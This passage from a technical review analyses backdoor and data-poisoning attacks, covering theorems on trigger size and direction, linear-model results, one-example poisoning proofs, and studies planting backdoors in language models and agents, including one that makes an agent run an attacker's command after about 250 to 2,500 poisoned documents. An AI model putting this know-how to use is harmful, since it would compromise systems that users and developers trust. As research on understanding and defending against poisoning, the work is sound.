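| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
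| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the hard condition, the models memorised most of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Both conditions were secret, so secrecy alone does not explain the difference. The hard condition uses only 16 numbers, so it is not cryptographically secure. Kaneko relies instead on the known difficulty of learning such functions by gradient descent.

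The hard condition also shows why a lack of overlap does not guarantee a working backdoor. Every sequence either satisfies the condition or does not, so triggers and non-triggers never overlap, and the bias from overlap is zero. A learner could succeed by memorising every possible sequence, but there are 2^160 of them. The attack fails because training cannot learn the poisoned regression function from a realistic amount of data, whereas Wang and colleagues assume that it can (Assumption 3).

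In a second experiment, the backdoor had to respond only when all of k chosen strings appeared in a text, with k from 1 to 10. Both the attacker and the defender needed more examples to reach 95% accuracy as k grew. The numbers of examples tested ran from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps, and the defender needed either the same number as the attacker or the next one up. The attacker and defender also scored similarly on three published attacks, with 0.86 and 0.84 for the one based on sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 for writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for word statistics.

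In these comparisons, the defender has correctly labelled triggers, which may be hard to obtain in practice. Kaneko therefore repeated the test with several strings, using an existing search method to propose likely triggers and the backdoored model's responses as labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than before. With three to eight, it needed about one step more. With ten, most runs did not reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

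## When clean data vary a little along the trigger: low-variance directions and the size a trigger needs

As far as anyone can measure, photographs vary at least slightly in every direction. Some triggered inputs therefore still fall among the clean ones, and the bias from this overlap is no longer exactly zero. For such data, Wang and colleagues prove lower bounds on the poisoned model's risks (Theorem 2). Theorem 3 combines these with the upper bounds of Theorem 1 to find how large a trigger must be when each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

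### A floor under the risk

Theorem 2 assumes that the density of each class never rises as we move away from the class mean. An input that starts near m₁ − η lands near m₁, the mean of class 1, when the attacker adds the trigger. It then puts the attacker's label 0 in the middle of class 1. Let g be the lowest density of class 1 within a fixed distance c of m₁ − η. If s is greater than 2c, then under squared error

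r_cl(f̂_poi) ≥ ρ²·C₁·g² − C₂·√r_poi(f̂_poi)

r_bd(f̂_poi) ≥ (1−ρ)²·C₁·g² − C₂·√r_poi(f̂_poi)

C₁ and C₂ depend only on the clean data and c. As the learning error r_poi shrinks, the last term disappears but the first does not, so more data cannot reduce either risk below the first term. With 5% poison, the first term is 361 times as large for triggered inputs as for clean ones.

### Why the trigger must grow with the data

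In Theorem 3, both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, and all its eigenvalues are above zero. The clean model's risk shrinks like n^(−γ) for some positive γ, the poisoning ratio is fixed, and Assumption 3 holds. The theorem makes two claims:

1. Among all triggers of size s, the attacker should choose s·u_p, where u_p is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, σ_p.
2. Along u_p, there are constants c₁ < c₂ such that the attack succeeds in the rate sense if s² ≥ c₂·ln n and is unsuccessful if s² ≤ c₁·ln n.

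The trigger must grow like √(ln n), because the bias from a fixed trigger stays the same while the clean model's risk keeps falling.

For the upper constant, Wang and colleagues use the probability that a clean input lies at least s/4 from its class mean along u_p. For Gaussian data, this probability is roughly e^(−s²/(32σ_p)), which is at most n^(−γ) when s² is at least 32σ_pγ·ln n. For the lower constant, they compare e^(−s²/(2σ_p)) with n^(−γ), and the two are equal when s² = 2σ_pγ·ln n.

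If the variance along u_p is 0.01, n = 10,000 and γ = 0.5, then ln n is about 9.21, and the two constants give trigger sizes of 1.21 and 0.30, or about 12 and 3 standard deviations. These sizes are illustrative because the calculation ignores constant factors. The calculation of the smaller size also omits the exponents in Theorem 2. Restoring them changes 2σ_pγ to σ_pγ/2 and lowers that size to 0.15.

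Under squared error, we can find the leading constant exactly if the two classes have the same mean along u_p, though Wang and colleagues do not do this calculation. A clean input starts to look like a triggered one when its coordinate along u_p is about s/2 above the mean. The probability of this is roughly e^(−s²/(8σ_p)), and the average squared bias shrinks at the same exponential rate. The threshold is therefore s² = 8σ_pγ·ln n, which gives a trigger size of 0.61 in the example.

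| Variance along the trigger | Size from 2σ_pγ | Size from 8σ_pγ | Size from 32σ_pγ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 6.07 | 12.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.121 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three sizes are proportional to the standard deviation, so they go to zero as the variance does. The last row is the degenerate case of Theorem 4, where any trigger size above zero is enough. The sample size matters much less. Increasing n from ten thousand to a hundred million multiplies each size by only √2.

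An attack can start working well in practice long before or after it counts as successful in the rate sense. Suppose that 5% of the training data are poisoned, the variance along the trigger is 0.01, and the learner knows f_poi exactly. For an input whose clean label is certainly 1, the learner switches to label 0 when the input is more likely than not to carry the trigger. For a trigger of size s, this happens when the input's coordinate along the trigger exceeds the clean mean by more than s/2 + 0.01·ln(19)/s.

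| Trigger size | Standard deviations | Trigger works | Clean inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 70% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 99.4% | 0.02% |
| 1.2 | 12 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

A trigger of six standard deviations works on 99.4% of these inputs, however large n is. It still counts as unsuccessful in the limit under Definition 2, because it keeps failing on the other 0.6%.

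Wang and colleagues say their method works for any density, Gaussian or not, that satisfies the condition on falling density, but how fast the trigger must grow depends on the distribution. With exponential tails, the trigger must grow like ln n, so going from ten thousand examples to a hundred million doubles it. With a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it must grow like n^(γ/3), so it grows by a factor of 4.6 over the same range. If the clean coordinates all lie in an interval of width w, a trigger longer than w leaves no overlap and need not grow. Pixel brightness is bounded, so the √(ln n) rule cannot hold for images as n keeps growing.

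### Is the smallest-variance direction really the best?

The proof of the first claim finds the direction that minimises the bounds, not the risks. In the example, the trigger sizes from the two bounds differ by a factor of four, so a direction with a worse bound could still have a lower risk.

The proof also says "minimize" where it should say "maximise" when it describes how the attacker should choose ηᵀΣ⁻¹η, the squared length of the trigger measured in units of the data's spread. For a trigger of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ, this quantity is s²/σ, so minimising it would select the direction with the largest variance. Maximising it does lead to u_p.

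A direct argument partly supports the conclusion. Two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance Σ, one shifted by η, overlap less as ηᵀΣ⁻¹η increases, so u_p is the best direction for reducing the overlap between class 1 and its own triggered copies. But triggered copies of class 0 can also overlap with class 1 if the class means differ along u_p. The attacker can avoid this by reversing the trigger or making it long enough.

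The formula also suggests why a small patch can work in the corner of a photograph, where individual pixels vary a great deal. In the earlier example, two neighbouring pixels each have variance v, and their correlation is 0.98. Changing only one of them is a trigger along a direction with variance v. But the other pixel largely predicts its value, and ηᵀΣ⁻¹η accounts for this, so the overlap is the same as for a trigger of equal size along a direction with variance 0.04v. Brightening both pixels together is much less effective, because they are often brighter together in clean images.

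### Simulations and published attacks

Wang and colleagues tested their theory on the two Gaussian clouds introduced earlier. The clouds' centres lie 6 apart on a horizontal line, and each cloud has variance 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. They drew 100 training examples with ρ = 0.2 and used triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles to the line from class 0 to class 1. They used a kernel smoother, which predicts an average of the training labels, weighted towards nearby examples. They repeated each setting 20 times and measured errors on 1,000 test inputs.

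Longer triggers reduced the error on both clean and triggered inputs. The error on triggered inputs also depended strongly on the angle and was lowest for the vertical trigger, the direction in which the clean data vary least. But the vertical direction is also perpendicular to the line between the class means, so the simulation does not show which property made the trigger effective. A horizontal trigger of length 5 that points towards class 1 moves class 0 to within one unit of the class 1 centre, which would increase the error even if the variance were the same in every direction. Theorem 1 does not apply to this horizontal trigger because the theorem requires a length of at least 24 at that angle.

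Adding a third coordinate would separate the two explanations. Suppose it has variance 3 and the same mean in both classes, so a trigger along it, like the vertical one, is perpendicular to the line between the means. With ρ = 0.2 and a trigger of length 3, a perfect learner would give the attacker's label to 96% of triggered inputs that clearly belong to class 1 if the trigger is vertical, but to only 53% if it lies along the new coordinate. Low variance therefore helps the attacker in theory, though the published simulation does not isolate its effect.

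Wang and colleagues also compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network: the BadNets patch; WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image; and Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend, which aim to keep poisoned and clean images close together in the network's features. For each coordinate, the researchers divided the change made by the attack by the standard deviation and plotted the result against the variance. WaNet and the two adaptive attacks made larger relative changes in low-variance coordinates, which the researchers take as confirmation of the theory.

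This is weak evidence, because dividing by the standard deviation produces some of the pattern automatically. If an attack changes two coordinates by 10 grey levels each, and their standard deviations are 10 and 50, the relative changes are 1 and 0.2. The plots also do not relate these changes to how often each attack works. To test the theory, we would need to measure the success rates of equal-sized triggers in different directions.

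### The adaptability hypothesis

The same seven researchers had earlier proposed a more general explanation in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They suggest that in an effective attack, adding the poisoned data has little effect on predictions for the original data, provided that the two sets are far apart. They based the hypothesis on a theoretical study of kernel methods and tested it on deep networks with standard image datasets and recent attacks. The experiments supported it, but it remains a hypothesis for deep networks.

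A kernel smoother shows why distance should matter. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth h, a distance s between an input and a training example multiplies that example's weight by e^(−s²/(2h²)). The table assumes that clean inputs do not vary along the trigger and that 5% of the training data are poisoned. It gives the share of the total weight that comes from poisoned examples at a clean input, and from clean examples at a triggered input.

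| Trigger size | Poisoned share at a clean input | Clean share at a triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| h | 3.1% | 92% |
| 2h | 0.7% | 72% |
| 3h | 0.06% | 17% |
| 4h | under 0.01% | 0.6% |

Even at s = h, the poison barely affects clean predictions. But if the nearby clean labels are all 1, the trigger starts working only at some s between 2h and 3h. The hypothesis concerns only predictions on clean data, so it does more to explain why an attack can go unnoticed than why the trigger works. Wang and colleagues note that the earlier work does not quantify how effective a given attack is.

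Li and Liu summarise the result by saying that the attack can succeed if the model class is "adaptive" to the poisoned distribution. In the kernel example, this depends on the bandwidth h. A learner with a small h can treat nearby inputs differently, while one with a large h barely distinguishes triggered inputs from clean ones.

### A linear model with the test strength held fixed

According to Theorem 3, larger triggers make the attack more effective, and the results of the experiment with patches of different brightness are broadly consistent with this. Flynn and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that making the trigger stronger in training can weaken the attack. They study linear classifiers and calculate the learned weights directly instead of bounding the risk.

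In their model, the labels −1 and +1 are equally common. The inputs in each class are Gaussian with covariance Σ and have mean −m or m. The attacker takes a share ρ of the training set, all from class −1, adds s·u and changes the labels to +1. The learner then chooses weights θ that minimise

(1/n)·Σᵢ L(yᵢ·θᵀxᵢ) + (λ/2)·|θ|²

where L is a convex loss and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions p grows in proportion to n, so the results include errors that come from having limited data.

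The attack depends on a(s) = uᵀθ, the weight that the model learns along the trigger. A trigger with test strength s_test raises an input's score by s_test·a(s). With the squared loss ½(1 − y·θᵀx)², there is an exact formula for the limiting average of this weight. In the simplest case, m and u are eigenvectors at right angles, with variances σ_m and σ_u, and

a(s) = τρQ·s / (A·B + τρP·s²)

where

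- A = λ + τσ_m + τ|m|²
- B = λ + τσ_u
- P = λ + τσ_m + τ(1−ρ)|m|²
- Q = λ + τσ_m + 2τ(1−ρ)|m|²

The number τ corrects for the limited sample. It is close to 1 when there are many more examples than dimensions, and it does not depend on the trigger.

The numerator grows in proportion to s and the denominator eventually grows like s², so a(s) rises from zero, reaches a single peak and then falls. The peak is at

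s*² = A·B/(τρP)

For small ρ, A and P are nearly equal, so s* is approximately √((λ/τ + σ_u)/ρ). The weight on u grows with s until s reaches s*, then shrinks because a smaller weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples. For very large s, the weight falls roughly as 1/s. Raising the training strength beyond s* therefore makes a test trigger of fixed strength less effective.

The decline also occurs with the logistic loss, for which Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight falls at least as fast as (log s)/s, up to a constant. They attribute the decline to the loss's flat tail. The tail cannot be the only cause, because the squared loss has no such tail and still gives just as definite a peak. As with the hinge loss, a larger trigger needs less weight.

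### When "larger is better" still holds

Wang and colleagues use the same trigger size in training and testing. If we do the same in the formula of Flynn and colleagues, by setting s_test = s, the average score of a triggered input from class −1 is

[τρP·s² − τ(1−2ρ)|m|²·B] / [A·B + τρP·s²]

This rises steadily from a negative value towards +1, the attacker's target, without peaking. The weight per unit of trigger may be falling, but the trigger grows faster than the weight falls. So the two results are compatible. A larger trigger helps if the attacker can use it at test time, but exaggerating it only in training eventually weakens the attack.

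The penalty matters as well. If the clean data do not vary along u, then σ_u = 0, B = λ, and the peak is at

s* = √(A·λ/(τρP))

This goes to zero as λ does, as long as there are more training examples than dimensions. With many more examples than dimensions and little poison, it is close to √(λ/ρ), which is also the threshold for a classifier trained with an averaged hinge loss and the same penalty. The table shows the peak for |m| = 1, σ_m = 1, ρ = 0.05 and τ = 1.

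| Variance along the trigger | Peak, λ = 0.01 | Peak, λ = 0.0001 | Largest weight, λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.55 | 4.53 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 16 |

When the variance is 1, reducing the penalty hardly moves the peak, because the clean data also limit the weight along u. When the variance is zero, only the penalty limits that weight, so as λ goes to zero, the average score of a triggered input approaches +1 for every trigger size s above zero, provided the attacker uses the same size at test time. This is the linear counterpart of Theorem 4.

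When there are more dimensions than examples, the peak may stay above zero even as the penalty λ goes to zero. The peak depends on λ/τ, and when the data vary in more than n directions, the equation for τ makes τ shrink along with λ, so the ratio need not go to zero. The shortage of data then acts like a penalty. Wang and colleagues avoid this case by keeping p fixed while n grows.

### Why a stronger training trigger improves clean accuracy

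When the training strength s is zero, the poisoned examples are mislabelled inputs from class −1, and they reduce the model's weight along m, the direction that separates the classes. As s increases, the model can fit these examples using their trigger, so they reduce that weight less. Flynn and colleagues show that the weight along m rises with s. In the example from the last table, with almost no penalty, mᵀθ rises from 0.45 to about 0.49.

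A larger weight along m does not by itself make a classifier more accurate, because doubling all the weights doubles every score without changing its sign. For the Gaussian classes, clean accuracy is Φ(θᵀm/√(θᵀΣθ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Multiplying θ by a positive constant does not change the ratio inside Φ.

The improvement occurs because the random errors that a limited training set always causes in the weights do not grow in proportion to the weight along m, so they matter less when the signal is stronger. Using the means and covariances of CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and cars, Flynn and colleagues estimated that these errors account for 19.7% of the variance of the scores, the direction m for 79.9% and the trigger for less than 0.5%. If n is much larger than p, the errors disappear and clean accuracy levels off for strong triggers.

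The trigger's contribution to the variance is σ_u·a(s)². This is the loss in clean accuracy from putting weight along u, since clean inputs also vary in that direction. It is zero for a degenerate direction, however large the weight.

### The best direction for a linear model

For the squared loss, the learned weight depends on the trigger's direction only through

uᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹u

where I is the identity matrix. The weight increases with this quantity at every training strength, and the quantity is largest, at 1/(λ + τσ_p), when u is the eigenvector with the smallest variance. This supports the first claim of Theorem 3 with a calculation of the weight itself, not only a bound. However, the trigger must be nearly perpendicular to m, and to what Σ makes of m when applied repeatedly. Flynn and colleagues argue that almost any direction meets this condition in high dimensions, and that an ordinary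 patch has no reason to line up with the difference between two classes.

The penalty limits what an attacker gains from a direction with very low variance. If λ = 0.01 and τ = 1, lowering the variance from 1 to 0.01 increases the quantity about fiftyfold, from 0.99 to 50. Lowering the variance from 0.01 to zero only doubles the quantity, to 100. Once the variance is well below λ/τ, a regularised linear model behaves almost as if the direction were degenerate, so an attacker gets nearly the full benefit without exact degeneracy.

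### Tests on aeroplanes and cars

Flynn and colleagues tested these predictions with logistic regression and in the ResNet-18 experiment described earlier. Both experiments used the 12,000 aeroplane and car images in CIFAR-10, about 9,600 of them for training. The trigger was a 2-by-2 patch in the top-left corner. Its 12 colour values were scaled to form a vector of length 1, so the fixed test strength of 0.5 raises each value by about 37 on the 0-to-255 scale. They tried 20 training strengths, with 25 runs for each.

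For logistic regression, clean accuracy rose steadily with the training strength, while attack success rose to a peak and then fell. Artificial Gaussian data with the same class means and covariance as the photographs gave results that closely matched both those for the real images and the theoretical predictions. The means and covariance therefore seem to determine most of this linear classifier's behavior, even though photographs are not Gaussian.

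Attack success also peaked in the ResNet-18 runs, and clean accuracy rose too. In a separate test, the researchers set both strengths to 0.5 and used as triggers 20 eigenvectors of the data that covered the whole range of variances. The attack worked best along the low-variance eigenvectors. This is better evidence than Wang and colleagues' comparison of published attacks, because all the triggers had the same size.

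But the eigenvectors differ in spatial pattern as well as variance. In photographs, low-variance directions tend to be fine patterns in which neighbouring pixels change in opposite ways. A convolutional network may detect such patterns easily for reasons other than their low variance, such as its small filters, and the linear theory would not explain that advantage.

### Where the peak lies in deep networks

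Other experiments confirm that attack success can rise and then fall as training strength increases, but they suggest a different reason in deep networks. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, varied the training and test strengths separately for seven kinds of attack on four image datasets. Depending on the attack, strength meant the trigger's opacity, size or amplitude, or how much it distorted the image. Success generally peaked when the training strength roughly matched the test strength. With the training strength fixed, success rose with the test strength.

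In the linear formula, the training strength at which the learned weight peaks depends on the variance, the penalty and the poisoning ratio, but not on the test strength. The training strength at which attack success peaks can shift a little with the test strength, because the weight along m also changes, but it need not equal the test strength. A nonlinear model may, like the nearest-neighbour learner, fail to respond to a test trigger less than half as strong as the training trigger. The best training strength would then depend on the test strength. Lin and colleagues observed this dependence and describe the network as overfitting to strong triggers.

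Mixing trigger strengths in the training data largely removes the problem. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Lin and colleagues measured the lowest attack success rate across a range of test opacities. This worst-case rate was 10.61% for the best attack trained at a single opacity and 92.77% for an attack trained at both full and one-tenth opacity. The network learns to respond to weak triggers from the faint examples, and the strong examples make the pattern easier to learn. An attacker who does not know how clearly the trigger will appear later can therefore train on several strengths.

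## How few poisoned examples are enough

Theorem 4 keeps the poisoning ratio ρ fixed, so the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to the training data. If an attacker can plant only a fixed number of examples, ρ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the bound on backdoor risk, r_poi(f̂_poi)/ρ, becomes useless. With a single poisoned example, ρ = 1/n and the bound is n times the risk on the mixture. If that risk is 1/√n, the bound is √n, which is 100 at n = 10,000, while a squared-error risk can never exceed 1.

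A better proof could not simply remove this factor. A model that ignores the trigger makes errors on triggered inputs, but these add at most ρ to its squared-error risk on the mixture. If ρ shrinks as fast as the clean model's risk, Assumption 3 can hold for a model that never learns the trigger. Also, in the set-up of Wang and colleagues, each example carries the trigger with probability ρ, so at ρ = 1/n there is a 37% chance that the training set contains no poisoned examples.

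### A ratio that shrinks as the data grow

Wang and colleagues do not resolve this case. In Remark 3, they conjecture that an attack with a vanishing ratio may succeed or fail depending on the clean data and the learning algorithm. For a learner that takes a majority vote among the k nearest training examples, they suggest the outcome may depend on how k compares with ρ.

In the earlier example, clean inputs lie evenly along a segment of length 1, and the trigger moves them off it at a right angle. If s = 0.1 and k = 25, every clean example is at least 0.1 away from a triggered input. Where the clean label is always 1, the trigger therefore works whenever at least 13 poisoned examples are closer than that. With 125 poisoned examples, an average of 25 are within this distance, and there are at least 13 more than 99% of the time (ignoring the ends of the segment). This result does not depend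 on the number of clean examples.

This result requires the trigger to point along the unused direction. If it pointed along the segment, the poisoned examples would lie among the clean ones and make up only a share ρ of the neighbours, so adding clean data would overwhelm their effect.

When labels are noisy, k has to grow with n for the clean model's risk to go to zero, and the number of poisoned examples must grow in proportion to k. If k is √n, for example, ρ can shrink like 1/√n and the trigger will still work.

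Wang and colleagues tried eight poisoning ratios in their MNIST experiment with the faint corner patch. The counts below assume that they used all 60,000 training images.

| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 99% | 41% |
| 1% | 600 | 98% | 92% |
| 5% | 3,000 | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 6,000 | 98% | 99% |
| 50% | 30,000 | 98% | 100% |
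| 90% | 54,000 | 94% | 100% |
| 95% | 57,000 | 91% | 100% |
| 99% | 59,400 | 42% | 100% |

The pattern agrees with the factors in the two bounds. The factor 1/ρ is 1,000 in the top row, where the trigger often fails, and 1/(1−ρ) is 100 in the bottom row, where clean accuracy collapses. The attack does well on both measures across a wide range of ratios in between. But every row uses the same training set size, so we can't tell from the table whether learning the trigger requires a certain share of poisoned data or a certain number of poisoned images. Li and Liu varied both in their MNIST experiment and found that success depended mostly on the number of poisoned images.

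### One example in a random direction

Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. They avoid the 37% problem by assuming that the training set always includes the attacker's example. In the 2026 revision of their paper, the attacker needs to know the type of model, how the learner trains it, the number of examples n, the constant C in the regularised loss, an upper bound R on the length of clean inputs, and an upper bound B on the size of the model's scores. The attacker does not need to know any of the other training examples or find an unused direction.

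The attacker picks a direction at random and adds one point of length r along it, with label +1. In high dimensions, such a direction is almost perpendicular to any given input. The squared cosines of the angles between an input and p perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine with a random direction averages 1/p. For MNIST, where p = 784, a typical cosine is about 1/28, which puts the angle about two degrees from a right angle. The proof needs an upper limit τ on the cosine that holds for all the training inputs at once. For 1,000 MNIST images, τ = 0.14 works with a probability of about 95%.

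For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the argument is by contradiction. Suppose that training has finished and the poisoned point's score is still below 1. Now move the weights slightly in the direction of the poisoned point:

1. The poisoned point's loss falls at a rate of C·r².
2. The penalty on large weights rises at a rate equal to the point's score, which is below 1.
3. The losses of the n clean examples rise at a combined rate of at most C·nτR·r, because each has length at most R and is nearly perpendicular to the poisoned point.

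If the first rate exceeds the other two together, the move lowers the total loss, so training cannot have finished. The poisoned point must therefore have a score of at least 1 whenever

r > ½·(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

As with an unused direction, the attacker can then trigger the backdoor by adding B times the poisoned point to any clean input.

For large n, the required length is about nτR, so it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the training set. The table gives the result for linear classifiers on four of the data sets that Peinemann and colleagues used, with τ chosen to hold with 95% probability.

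| Data set | n | p | τ | Sufficient length of poisoned point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (sample) | 1,000 | 784 | 0.14 | 140R |
| Spambase (e-mails) | 2,000 | 57 | 0.52 | 1,000R |
| Phishing (websites) | 5,000 | 30 | 0.70 | 3,500R |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 0.088 | 4,400R |

A poisoned point with 140 times the largest norm of any clean image would be impossible to miss. In tables with few columns, a random direction is not even approximately perpendicular to all the data.

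If the attacker places the trigger along a direction in which the clean data do not vary, every clean input is exactly perpendicular to the poisoned point after centring. Then τ = 0, and the condition reduces to the threshold 1/√C, regardless of the number of clean examples. But the attacker must know such a direction.

With more poisoned examples, each one can also be shorter. If a share ρ of the training examples are copies of the poisoned point, the same argument gives a length of about τR/ρ, which no longer grows in proportion to n. With 5% poison, the length for the MNIST sample falls from 140R to about 3R.

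The proof covers the worst case, in which every clean example opposes the poisoned point as strongly as possible. In a trained linear classifier, the effects of the clean examples largely cancel out, so a much shorter poisoned point may be enough.

Regression is harder for the attacker, who wants a particular output and not just the right sign. The corresponding theorem requires a length of about 20nτR to bring the poisoned point's prediction within 0.1 of a target value of 1. The attacker also has to adjust the patch size for each input, and the theorem assumes they can query the poisoned model to do this.

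### The same attack on neural networks

The theorem for neural networks covers fully connected ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero when their weighted input sum is negative. The networks must have no intercepts and very wide layers, and their weights must stay close to their random starting values, as in lazy training. Peinemann and colleagues follow the output at the poisoned point during training and show that it keeps rising until it is close to the attacker's target, if the point is far enough from the origin.

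A strong patch can then transfer this response to other inputs. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without intercepts doubles its output. If the attacker adds a large enough multiple of the poisoned point to an ordinary input, the sum points in nearly the same direction as the poisoned point, so the network's output has the same sign as it does for the poisoned point.

The required length again contains a term proportional to n, and here an unused direction does not remove it. A wide ReLU layer with random weights brings inputs closer together. If the angle between two inputs is φ, the cosine between their features after the layer is approximately

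cos φ + (sin φ − φ·cos φ)/π

For perpendicular inputs, this is 1/π, or about 0.32. It rises to about 0.49 after a second layer and about 0.60 after a third. Even if the poisoned point is perpendicular to every clean input, its features overlap with theirs from the first hidden layer onwards. Clean examples can therefore still counteract it, and the theorem's bound still increases with n.

### Tests on seven data sets

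Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on two image datasets and five tabular ones. They turned the image datasets into two-class problems, with odd against even digits for MNIST and vehicles against animals for CIFAR-10. The tabular datasets were Spambase, Phishing, Covertype (types of forest), Parkinsons (patients' symptoms, predicted from voice recordings) and Abalone (the age of shellfish). The last two are regression tasks. They used linear models and ReLU networks with three or five hidden layers, and averaged each result over ten random splits of the data.

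With one poisoned example in training, the classifiers gave the attacker's label to every test input with the patch. Performance on clean data usually stayed about the same but dropped modestly in some cases. In the regression tasks, the attack was less accurate when the attacker could not query the model and had to use the true labels instead of the model's predictions.

The poisoned points were much shorter than the proofs require. For Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons, they were no longer than the longest clean input. The linear theorem would require about a thousand times that length on Spambase.

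A poisoned point of normal length can still stand out. About half the entries of a random direction are negative, and an ordinary image file cannot store negative brightness. The point can also look nothing like the other data, because the attacker chose its direction without regard to what real inputs look like. The patch may be even more conspicuous. On Spambase its length was within the normal range, but on CIFAR-10 it was about four times as long as the longest clean image, which would push many pixels far outside their permitted range. An attack with such a patch is possible only if the attacker can feed numbers directly to the model.

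In an earlier version of the paper, the attacker used the direction of smallest variance instead of a random one. The attacker must know the covariance matrix to find this direction, but it is closer to the case where clean data do not vary along the direction at all. The variance along it was 0.0004 for Spambase and 0.03 for Phishing, and the poisoned point had length 10 for both datasets.

| Data set | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, one poisoned example | Attack success, no poison | Attack success, one poisoned example |
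|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 82.9% | 81.8% | 18.3% | 100% |
| Phishing | 92.5% | 92.4% | 0.02% | 100% |

For Parkinsons, the smallest variance was 6.5 × 10⁻¹². A poisoned point of length 1 gave the attacker the intended output to three decimal places, and the mean squared error on clean data rose from 0.165 to 0.166. A one-example attack on a linear model can therefore work even if the variance is not exactly zero. But these triggers were large, since a length of 10 is hundreds of standard deviations along the Spambase direction.

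### 250 documents in a language model's training text

Souly and colleagues asked how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a large language model. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption attacking them would take more poisoned documents.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word). They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

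Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work.

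The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of more than 20 without weakening the attack. In the largest run, 1/ρ is about 620,000, which is far too large for a bound like Wang and colleagues' to be informative.

In most of these runs, larger models were trained on more text, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples might have compensated for the dilution. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of clean data separately by fine-tuning a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo.

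In another experiment, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoning ratio from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack also needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, the group of examples used for a single update. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

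### How the number depends on the planted behaviour

Later experiments on language models also found thresholds, but at very different numbers of poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) trained models to answer "Sure" to harmful requests that contained the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in an agent, a model that can operate other software. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the model further on clean data, as a developer would.

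| Study | Stage poisoned | Model size (parameters) | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning | 1–8 billion | About 50 | Success rises sharply, then levels off |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.6–13 billion | 250 | Works at every size |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | 4 billion | Under 750 | Never works |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | 4 billion | 1,000 or more | Often works |
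| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 4 billion | 2,500 | Works on 1.4% of prompts |

The 161 runs in *SilentCall* help test whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the required 90% success rate, even when they made up almost half of the data. Grouping the runs by share showed no steady trend. Clean data affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Among the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 showed the planted behaviour on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test than the hundredfold range of Souly and colleagues.

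Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training text grows. They do show that 250 are not always enough. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With a rare string of characters as the trigger and 0.1% of the data poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the attack on a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 20% of prompts. The rate was 0.8% at 0.01% poison and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The researchers attribute the slight rise to noise, because they trained only one model at each ratio.

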